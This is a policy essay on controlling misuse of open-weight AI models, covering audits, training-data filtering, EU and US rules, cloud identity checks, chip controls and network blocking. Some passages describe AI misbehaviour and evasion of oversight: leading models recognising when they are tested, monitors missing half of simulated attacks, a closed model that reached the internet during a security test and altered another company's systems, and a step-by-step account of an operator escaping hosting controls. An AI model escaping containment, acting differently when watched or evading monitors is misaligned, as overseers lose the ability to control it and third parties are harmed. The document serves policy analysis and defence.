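A licence or a zone is only as reliable as the test behind it. In an ordinary safety test, the examiner sends the model requests and scores its answers, which resembles what a customer could do with a closed model. The same test can make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because the examiner may record refusals that an attacker could remove in an afternoon.

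In a full-access audit, examiners receive the model's weights. They fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests, train it further in a dangerous skill, and measure how much it can do. They also compare the result with what people can already do with other models to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm that this release would add. OpenAI's researchers ran such a test in 2025, adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with open and closed alternatives.

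Tse and colleagues cite another reason to test models without their safeguards. In experiments, larger models had a larger safety gap, which is the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards. Testing only the guarded version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve.

The UK AI Security Institute rated the available methods for managing open-weight models, and described the ratings as its technical staff's best guesses. It placed two methods among the most important: full-access audits, which measure a model's risk before the developer decides whether to publish it, and filtering training data, which reduces that risk.

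Audits may not show how a model behaves elsewhere, because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An audit also measures only what examiners can get out of a model with the methods available at the time. Better fine-tuning or a better agent framework may get more out of the same weights a year later. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially, but if the result is worrying, developers cannot recall weights they have already released.

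### Filtering the training data

The most promising way to make an open-weight model safer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, an attacker cannot recover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals and has to teach it to the model, which requires data, expertise and computing power.

The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this by removing harmful material from a model's training data and then trying to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The tenfold advantage over later defences mentioned above comes from this test. The filtered models lost little of their general performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

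Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They compare successful and failed attempts and suggest that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well against narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as offensive language. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

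Cyberattacks are hard to prevent by filtering training data. A developer can leave out much of virology and still sell a good programming assistant, but leaving out the study of software flaws is harder because programmers need to understand flaws to avoid them. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use programming as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness.

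Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data is also less effective when the model runs an agent. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use such information if somebody supplies it while the model is running. A chatbot depends on its user to supply it, but an agent with a web browser can look it up. Filtering still has some value, because the model may use the information less skilfully than one trained on it.

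### Training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model but is meant to make the safeguards hard to remove. Unlearning, a related method, is meant to erase that knowledge after training. Ideally, undoing either would cost an attacker nearly as much as training a new model.

Neither method has come close in published tests. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an attacker could undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 examples were needed to reverse unlearning. In late 2026 Tse and colleagues cited an experiment in which as few as ten were enough, even though the examples were unrelated to the forbidden subject. This is probably because unlearning hides knowledge without removing it, so a slight change to the model brings it back.

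Researchers are working on other designs. One puts a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public version, but researchers have tried this only at small scale. Another encrypts the weights so that they run only with the developer's authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this on a model as large as the leading ones, and it would take away much of what people value in open weights.

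Unreliable safeguards make the decision to publish a model's weights more important. Opponents of restriction can fairly object that conditions on release are pointless if the technical methods do not work. But if no safeguard will survive, the developer should judge the model by what it can do without any, and keep the weights private if those capabilities are too dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute lists keeping weights private among its methods and calls it a strong defence. If developers accept this reasoning, the decision depends mostly on the audit, because tamper resistance cannot justify publishing a model that fails one.

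In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the weaker answer that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for example through fine-tuning. This is true, but they have to do it through a service whose owner can notice and stop them.

### Where to draw the line

A legal restriction must define which models it covers, and the easiest things to measure go out of date. The American definition of a dual-use foundation model that NTIA used covered models with at least 10 billion parameters. The agency noted that people were making sexual images of children with far smaller models. The Stable Diffusion 3 family of image generators, for instance, ranged from 800 million to 8 billion parameters.

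Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so needs stricter supervision, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train this year would take about a ninth as many in two years, and the presumption would not cover the new model. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, but somebody must first notice that they are dangerous.

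Tse and colleagues would judge models by their abilities instead. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because anyone can modify it and nobody supervises its use. They also consider how well a society can withstand the harm. The same model might be too dangerous to publish while hospitals run unpatched software, and acceptable once they have patched it. This approach is sensible but hard to turn into law, since its four factors have no common scale and two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions.

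The attacks of autumn 2026 exposed a different weakness in proposals to restrict release. These usually focus on the strongest models, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier. But the ARTEX attackers relied heavily on DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. A rule for frontier models might not have covered these, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many models that people use for ordinary work. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. They suggest reviewing the threshold periodically, which could tighten the rule for later models but not for the Flash models already released.

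Researchers also disagree about which dangers to count. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control off their list, arguing that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse than closed release does. Barnett treats the release of a self-sustaining model as one of the hardest events to reverse. There is still little evidence from real incidents, but open weights remove one obstacle to replication, so leaving this danger out altogether seems a mistake.

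### What the EU can do about a published model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with open weights. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so Chinese developers are not exempt (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act spares developers of freely licensed open models some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

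According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model also takes on these duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. This rule gives a software company reason to be careful when it fine-tunes an open-weight model, but it will not deter a criminal who removes the safeguards under a false name.

Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that does not comply with such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

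This power is strong over a closed model, because the developer can switch off its service in Europe, but much weaker over published weights. The developer can take down its own download page, and law-abiding businesses would probably stop using the model. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. But neither step affects the copies people already have.

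The power is therefore most useful as a threat before publication. A developer that fears a large fine has reason to test its model properly and perhaps to delay release. But the Act does not require anyone to get permission before publishing weights, so the Commission may learn that a model is dangerous only after thousands of people have it.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. They also find that the AI Act itself contains little about the malicious use of agents, although the code of practice requires extensive precautions against misuse.

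### Whether the American testing framework covers open weights

A June 2026 executive order allows the US government to examine certain AI models up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary arrangement. The White House showed AI companies a framework for this on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy as saying it would not apply to open-weight models.

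The exemption for American open-weight models may not have been absolute. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency based on American press accounts, describes a framework for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

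As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The best-supported conclusion is that the framework exempted open-weight models when companies first saw it, and that officials intended to include the most capable ones. Whether they have done so is not publicly known.

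MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and smaller technology companies, and argues that it makes no sense. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under a blanket exemption, Muse Spark 1.2 would face less scrutiny than its predecessor because its weights were published, even though publishing them makes any mistake permanent.

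MacCarthy's argument for equal treatment is persuasive, but inclusion in a voluntary framework would achieve little by itself. The government could learn from a test that a model is dangerous and still have no power to forbid its publication. MacCarthy recognises this, and wants Congress to make the reviews compulsory and ban models that fail them.

### Developers in other countries

Even a compulsory American review would not cover many important models, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI are all Chinese companies. NTIA warned in 2024 that the risks would persist despite any US action unless other countries restricted their own developers. A national rule could make matters worse by holding back American open models while users everywhere downloaded Chinese ones.

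MacCarthy replies that a ban can work without being complete. Governments outlaw guns and images of child abuse even though some criminals still obtain them. He argues that a banned model would disappear from the large hosting sites and American cloud services, and would then be about as attractive to ordinary businesses as other goods on the dark web. This would greatly reduce casual use but do less to stop determined groups, who cause the most harm.

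He also sees market access as a way to influence developers abroad. If the United States made safety testing a condition of selling any model there, open or closed, Chinese companies would have a reason to comply and their government would have a reason to negotiate. In August, he wrote that he hoped the two countries would discuss this in their AI safety talks, due to begin in September.

Some Chinese developers seem willing to accept conditions on release. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and helped write a framework under which developers should suspend dangerous releases. A Chinese national standards committee has called for model developers and open-source communities to agree on rules about prohibited uses and responsibility for security. None of this obliges a company to withhold a model that its competitors are about to publish, and a single release is enough to make a dangerous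 model available to anyone.

Barnett therefore wants an international agreement that each side can verify. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to fear a catastrophe. The agreement would have to apply before a dangerous model existed, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't count the copies of a model's weights.

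## The case for controlling hosting, cloud computing and chips

To run an agent on open weights, somebody has to store the weights, load them onto suitable chips and connect those chips to the internet. Most people pay a company for at least one of these steps. These companies have offices, bank accounts and lawyers, so a government can regulate them even when the developer is in another country and the weights are already public. Supporters of this approach would put the main duties on chokepoints, the services and suppliers that many users depend on.

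Sources disagree about which chokepoints to use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act against misuse, but says governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise argues that the debate overrates chip restrictions and neglects cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Barnett puts more weight on chips because so few factories make the best ones. He thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding those already sold.

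### Sites that share models and frameworks

Hugging Face and GitHub act mainly under their own rules, which uploaders accept when they open an account. Hugging Face's content policy forbids malicious code, fraud and sexual material involving children, among other things. Its staff rely largely on user reports to find violations, and they can remove a model. An uploader can also "gate" a model, so that people have to log in, share contact details and sometimes wait for approval before downloading it. Gating creates a record of who downloaded the model, though people can often get around it with a false name and a throwaway email address.

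Models that no longer refuse harmful requests are hard to judge under these rules. A crime novelist, a security researcher and an extortionist may all use the same model, and a moderator cannot tell from the files who will download it. A description that advertises the model for crime, or an investigator's report that connects it to an attack, would be better evidence.

GitHub revised its policy in 2021 after security researchers objected when it removed a piece of published attack code. The new policy permits dual-use tools but forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. If a dual-use tool is very widely abused, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring a login, and remove it only as a last resort.

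ARTEX, the framework used against the South Korean banks, fits the permitted category fairly well, since its developer said it was for research and authorised testing. GitHub's exception for widespread abuse would not clearly have covered it, because that exception concerns campaigns that use GitHub itself to deliver harmful code, and the ARTEX attackers ran their own copies on their own servers. GitHub could write a stricter rule, such as requiring a verified account to download any framework that automates a whole intrusion. This would inconvenience professional testers only slightly, but it would not affect copies that people already had.

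Governments have some power over these sites. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content and decide what to do about them. But a security tool or a model that does not refuse requests is not generally illegal, so a report may give the site no legal reason to remove it.

American politicians have concentrated on where models come from. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, there is talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Hosting liability would affect the Chinese models that ARTEX attackers favour. But it would apply whether or not anyone had misused the model, and American businesses that use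 these models lawfully would lose their hosts.

### Companies that run open models for others

A company that runs an open-weight model for others usually sells access through an endpoint, an internet address to which a customer's software sends requests. The company can screen those requests, keep records, limit how fast new customers can use the service and suspend anyone who breaks its terms. Its contract with the customer allows these measures, but most of them are voluntary.

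Providers of closed models are beginning to check identities too. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government-issued ID and, in some cases, a selfie. A company hosting open models could do the same, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor with looser checks. That risk is the main reason for a legal requirement that applies to all hosting companies.

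A host that can see an agent's requests cannot always tell whether they are part of an attack. An agent testing a bank's security with the bank's permission sends much the same commands as one that is robbing it. The host could ask customers who do security testing to prove that the target's owner has agreed, which genuine testers can usually do, but it would still have to notice which customers to ask.

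Automated monitoring can help, though even well-funded companies miss a lot. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now has a monitoring system that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by agents. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic tested its own monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The system missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These monitors are designed to detect misbehaving agents, not customers who misuse them, so the figures do not transfer directly to a host. They still suggest that a host should not rely on monitoring alone.

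Resellers also make it harder for hosts to identify attackers. The South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case the host saw only the reseller's account. The host could require resellers to identify their customers, and cut off resellers that refuse.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A company that only rents out servers cannot see the requests sent to a model running on them, so it learns of most attacks from complaints. For example, a bank might trace an intrusion to an internet address, find out which cloud company owns it and write to that company's abuse department. The company can then check its records for which customer was using the address at the time, and suspend the account.

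Suspending a customer achieves little if they can return the next day under another name. Identity checks make suspensions harder to evade and give the police a name to start from. Banks have long had to make such checks under "know your customer" rules.

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for cloud computing. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rules would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run a written programme for identifying customers, and to report foreigners known to be training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rules would also have let the department bar particular foreigners, or people in particular countries, from American cloud services.

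The proposal was better suited to rented servers than to endpoints. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), it covered services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A rented server clearly qualifies, but an endpoint may not, because the host has already chosen the model and the customer only sends it text.

In other respects the definition was very broad. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it would cover content delivery networks, proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into addresses. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the scope was incoherent and the standard for an acceptable programme unclear. It also said that the proposal ignored which companies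 have access to customer information, and it wanted the department to promote the industry's own anti-abuse programmes first.

The department never finalized the proposal, so no general American rule requires a cloud company to verify who is renting a server. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that was the basis for requiring reports on training. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) points out that the proposal also implemented a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. The department could therefore still finalize the customer identification requirement, the part that matters most for harmful agents. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes a final rule as still pending, though VOVE ID has a commercial interest in identity checks.

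### What export controls can still reach

Export controls bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to particular buyers, without a licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still reduce the risk, though only at the right chokepoints.

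He begins with a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order had an immediate effect because one company controlled all access. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could have stopped only its own service.

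Even so, the legal basis was uncertain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the department relied on its powers over military and intelligence uses. The institute found it unclear whether using a model over the internet, without receiving its weights, counts as an export.

Export controls are difficult to apply to published weights. A licence officer needs to question the exporter and check the recipient, but anyone can download weights from a public page. American export rules also generally exempt information and software that their owner has published. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their developers can release them without exporting anything from the United States.

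The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The new export category, 4E091, did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it abolished the category in November 2026. The United States now has no export category specifically for model weights, although it can still send a company an individual order like the one Anthropic received.

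Just Security argues that a new control on open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the country. The control would also face a free-speech objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

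Controlling physical hardware is more promising, because a chip has one owner at a time and nobody can copy it. Khawam's general point is sound, but it depends on how much hardware a harmful agent needs. Export controls work best against people who want large numbers of chips.

### The November rule on rented computing

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had said in opinions since 2009 that it had no authority over cloud services. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase China's total AI computing power by about 60 per cent.

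Congress has considered changing the law. The House of Representatives passed a bill whose definition of remote access appears to include hosted models. The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure, although its examples of misuse include running an offensive cyber operation. IAPS recommends also covering managed services on which a customer can train or operate a model, because a company that is denied a bare server could use one of those instead.

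BIS then acted without waiting for a new law. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the chips instead of the service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

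The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 chip rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, can run on 32, and DeepSeek's Flash models need far fewer. A customer could therefore rent enough H100s to run more than twenty copies of Kimi K3 without reaching the threshold.

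The rule therefore targets large Chinese AI developers, and works against harmful agents only incidentally. It doesn't apply to a criminal who rents a single server, or to a spy who rents one through a front company in Europe. It may still help, because data centres now have to find out where their largest customers are based, and a later rule could extend this requirement to smaller customers.

### Computing caps for unidentified workloads

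Attestation lets someone check remotely what software a computer is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When software starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. The person checking can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints. Chips on sale today can do some of this, mainly so that customers can check that a cloud company has not tampered with their machines.

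The proposal would limit the computing available to any workload that cannot produce such proof. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists these caps as a hardware defence against large-scale misuse and against people who remove a model's safeguards. Gomes takes the idea from Petrie and colleagues, who work on FlexHEG, a design for chips that enforce rules and can prove they are doing so. Under a cap, a hospital's approved chatbot would run normally, while an unidentified program on hundreds of chips would slow down or stop.

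Deciding what should count as adequate proof is harder. Changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint completely, so an attacker could evade a list of banned models in seconds. A list of approved models would be more secure, but every business that fine-tuned its own version would need approval. The fingerprint also doesn't show what the model is being asked to do, so an approved model looks the same whether it is running an authorised security test or a criminal break-in. Attestation might be more useful for proving that a host has loaded a required monitor alongside the model, since the monitor can inspect the requests.

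The cap would also have to be very low. A limit of a few hundred chips would hinder secret training but leave an attacker plenty for inference. To stop an agent that runs on one powerful chip, the cap would have to apply to machines in universities, small companies and some homes. Barnett thinks catastrophically dangerous models would require control on this scale, but it would be a disproportionate response to today's cybercrime.

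No government imposes such a cap. Gomes recognises that older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties concerns would complicate the transition. Chips without the necessary features will stay in use for years, and their resale value would probably rise if new chips came with restrictions.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed chips that work only with valid authorisation. Each chip would hold a digital licence that expired after a fixed period. If an authority refused to renew the licence, the chip would stop working, even in a private building with no cloud company involved. This is the only one of the controls that could switch off hardware an attacker already owns.

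Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to ensure that every leading chip had the mechanism. A Chinese manufacturer has little reason to build in an off switch that a foreign government might influence.

The authority would also need to know which licence to withhold. A hospital under attack can see internet addresses but not chip serial numbers, and an address may belong to a relay on another continent. Investigators would have to trace the attack to a particular machine before they could disable it. By then, police in a cooperative country might be able to seize the machine, so withholding the licence would be most useful in countries that do not cooperate.

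A licensing system would create a new danger, because whoever controlled the signing keys could switch off a large share of the world's AI computing, including the defenders' share. Criminals and hostile governments would try hard to steal those keys, and some buyers would not trust the government that held them.

Products now sold as kill switches are designed for companies to stop their own agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, lets a company halt its agents and blocks the credentials they use. This is useful to a business whose agent has gone wrong, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

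### How one operator escapes the controls

A thief who wants an agent to break into dental clinics and steal patient records might choose DeepSeek-V4-Flash and start by paying a hosting company for access to an endpoint. The company can see the agent's requests for ways to get past a clinic's login page and use a stolen password. It also has the thief's payment details and perhaps a verified name. When it recognises the pattern, it closes the account.

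The thief now downloads the weights and rents a server with one B300 chip. Hugging Face has no reason to refuse the download, since the model has many lawful users. The cloud company cannot read the agent's requests in the normal course of business, so the requests are no longer screened. It can still check the customer's identity and act on complaints, but complaints may not reach it. If the agent framework runs on a second company's server, the clinics will see only that server's address. Investigators would have to get the second company's records to find out where the model is running.

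After another account suspension, the thief buys a machine to run the model. No cloud company is involved now, so none can check the thief's identity or suspend an account. The seller may have a record of the sale, but in most Western countries the buyer needs no export licence and the chip will work indefinitely. Only a licence required for the chip to keep working could stop the machine remotely, and no such licensing system exists. The agent's traffic still has to cross other companies' networks, where someone may be able to block it.

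| Control | Status in December 2026 | Rented endpoint | Rented server | Owned hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | In use, mostly voluntary | Works | Drops out | Drops out |
| Checking the customer's identity | Voluntary for most hosts; the US proposal of 2024 never became final | Works | Works | Drops out |
| Suspending the account | In use under hosts' contracts | Works | Works, if a complaint reaches the right company | Drops out |
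| Restricting downloads of the weights | In use on some sites | Has no effect | Works only before the download | Works only before the download |
| Chip export controls | In force for advanced chips and some buyers | May limit the host | May limit the host | May apply at purchase |
| Computing caps | Proposed | Would bind the host | Would work if the cap were low enough | Would work only on new chips |
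| Renewable chip licences | Proposed | Would bind the host | Would bind the host | Would work only on new chips |

Supporters can fairly reply that each move requires money, time and effort from the thief. Many of the unskilled attackers the FBI worries about would give up before configuring or buying a server. The controls would be much less effective against Storm-0940, the group Microsoft connects to the Chinese government, because a state can supply its own hardware.

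### Stolen computing

An attacker can also use a victim's account or keys instead of buying access, as the groups that Google and Amazon observed did. Identity checks do not help, because the account is in the victim's name. A renewable chip licence would not help much either, since the victim's chips would be properly licensed.

Cloud companies can also easily notice when a small accounting firm suddenly tries to rent sixteen GPUs in the middle of the night, and can hold the request until the customer confirms it by telephone. Default spending limits would reduce how much computing power an attacker could take before anyone looked. These measures also protect customers from large bills, so they are easier to justify than many others. Stolen machines outside the cloud are harder to police, though an ordinary office computer can run only a fairly small model.

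### Foreign providers

A strict rule in one country may send attackers to hosts in another. Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand towards unmonitored offshore providers, smuggled chips and informal services. Attackers refused in one country would have many others to try. He cites a 2024 count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and all other countries combined had 52.

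Smuggling makes the problem worse. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run more than 150 copies of Kimi K3 at once.

The United States can put pressure on foreign providers through the chips they buy. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing to Chinese customers, to its list of restricted entities, along with six others in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months. The paper considers ending smuggling and unregulated remote access a precondition for any coherent policy. But even vigorous enforcement works better against large suppliers than against an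 obscure host that has forty GPUs and doesn't check who its customers are.

### Privacy and cost

Identity checks collect passports and photographs from many honest people to find a few criminals. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that the stored data becomes a target. His example is a breach in Flanders that exposed the details of about 1.2 million people. The stolen data came from a company serving municipal recycling centres, so the case supports his general point about central databases more than his specific one about identity rules. The checks can also fail, as the deepfakes Amazon reported show.

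A narrower requirement would answer part of this objection. A government could require identity checks only for customers who rent the most powerful chips, and providers could record that a check took place without keeping a copy of the passport. Deepfakes would still defeat some checks, but needing a new false identity after every suspension would slow an attacker down.

Limiting the rule to companies that rent out advanced GPUs would also reduce its cost. The 2024 proposal would have imposed checks on companies that merely carry traffic or look up addresses, few of which could run a large model. Large cloud companies already verify many business customers and could absorb more checks. Small hosts would find them harder to afford, and some would close or move abroad. The narrower rule would spare most small hosts, but it would also miss agents that run on cheaper hardware.

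## The case for restricting network access

Even the thief who bought a machine to attack dental clinics has to reach them over other companies' networks. Responders can cut those connections on different scales. A clinic can unplug one computer, a government can disconnect a country, and people worried about rogue AI have asked whether anyone could switch off the whole internet. The narrow measures are routine and widely supported, but hardly anyone advocates shutting down the whole internet.

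If a model runs on the attacker's own machine, cutting its connection leaves it running, but its requests no longer reach anything outside. The agent loses access to new targets, to machines it might copy itself to, and to instructions from its operator or from other copies. The effect is greater when the model and the framework run in different places. Cutting the South Korean attacker's link to the reseller, for example, would probably have left the ARTEX framework without a model. An agent that holds its own weights needs no such link, so if it is already inside a hospital's network, it can keep encrypting files there after the hospital disconnects from the internet.

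### Isolating an infected machine

The owner of a machine can isolate it by unplugging its network cable, or by using security software to block every connection except the security team's. The agent can then no longer use that machine to reach others. In most attacks the model runs elsewhere, so the agent loses access to the isolated machine but can still look for another.

Isolation has to happen quickly, because Storm-0940 sometimes gained administrator privileges in less than three hours. In its notice of 5 December, the FBI advised organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review these actions afterwards.

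Any disruption from restricting network access falls mostly on the organisation that does it. Disconnecting an office laptop because of a false alarm wastes an employee's morning, but disconnecting the server that holds a hospital's prescriptions could delay treatment. An attacker might set off alarms to take such a server offline. A hospital could reasonably isolate laptops automatically and have a person decide whether to isolate the server, as long as someone is on duty to decide.

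### Blocking addresses and domains

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, and a firewall can discard all traffic from a list of addresses. In its notice, the FBI listed 102 addresses that attackers used, but told organisations to investigate before blocking any of them. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so an address that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business in December. Some of the attackers also guessed passwords through proxies, which relay other people's traffic, so their victims saw the proxies' addresses instead of the attackers'.

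A company that blocks an address shuts out only its own visitors. When an internet provider blocks one, all of its customers lose access to every website at that address, which may include many unrelated ones. Pennsylvania once required providers to block sites containing images of child abuse. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court struck the law down after hearing that efforts to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million lawful ones.

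Suspending a domain name is more precise. A domain name, such as example.org, is a readable name that computers translate into a numerical address. A registry keeps the list of names for each ending, such as .org, and registrars sell the names to the public. Either can suspend a name, which then stops working everywhere. This disables a fake login page, or stops an agent from using the name to find the server that holds its instructions. It has no effect on an agent that connects directly to numerical addresses, and an operator can buy a new name for a few pounds.

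Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic patterns. Barnett suggests this for detecting people who train a model across many small sites, though he warns that competent adversaries might evade it. The same approach might reveal an agent copying its weights, since a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is conspicuous. But people lawfully download open-weight models every day, and encryption would hide which transfers came from an agent.

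### Disconnecting a hosting network

Some hosting companies, which security researchers call "bulletproof", ignore complaints about their customers. These companies still pay larger networks to carry their traffic, and if those networks refuse, most of the internet can no longer reach their servers. The larger networks may refuse by choice or because a court order or sanctions require it. Disconnecting a company cuts off every agent, relay and control server it hosts, but also every lawful customer.

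Restricting a whole network's access can be an excessive response to a few bad machines. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), an automated weekly report on 25 networks it classes as bulletproof, counted 16,958 suspicious events from one network in the week to 9 November, of which a single machine sent 14,938, or 88 per cent. Two weeks earlier, it had traced 8,816 of another network's 8,835 events to one machine. The counts do not show whether any AI was involved, and the sensors' coverage varies from week to week. Still, blocking one address in each case would have stopped most of the recorded traffic without affecting anyone else.

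The argument for disconnecting a host's whole network is that a host that ignores complaints will give the attacker a new address when the old one is blocked. The best test for disconnection is therefore how the host responds to complaints. A company that closes abusive accounts when it learns of them should keep its connections, even if some of its customers are criminals.

### Requiring agents to identify themselves to websites

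Software that visits a website normally sends a short label, called a user agent, that names the program. According to the FBI, some ARTEX traffic carried labels such as "artex-auth-pentest", so a website could recognise it. But the sender chooses the label, and the FBI warns that attackers may change theirs after first surveying a target and add reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

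A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes one cryptographic key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so a website can check who sent it. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, promotes a standard for such signatures, and OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

A signature identifies an honest operator's agent, but a criminal's agent can omit it and pose as a person using a browser. Signatures therefore hinder criminals only if websites distrust visitors without them, including nearly all people. People would then face more puzzles, logins and identity checks, and anonymous browsing would become harder. A bank can justify such checks before a payment, but a public library has little reason to require them of someone looking up its opening hours.

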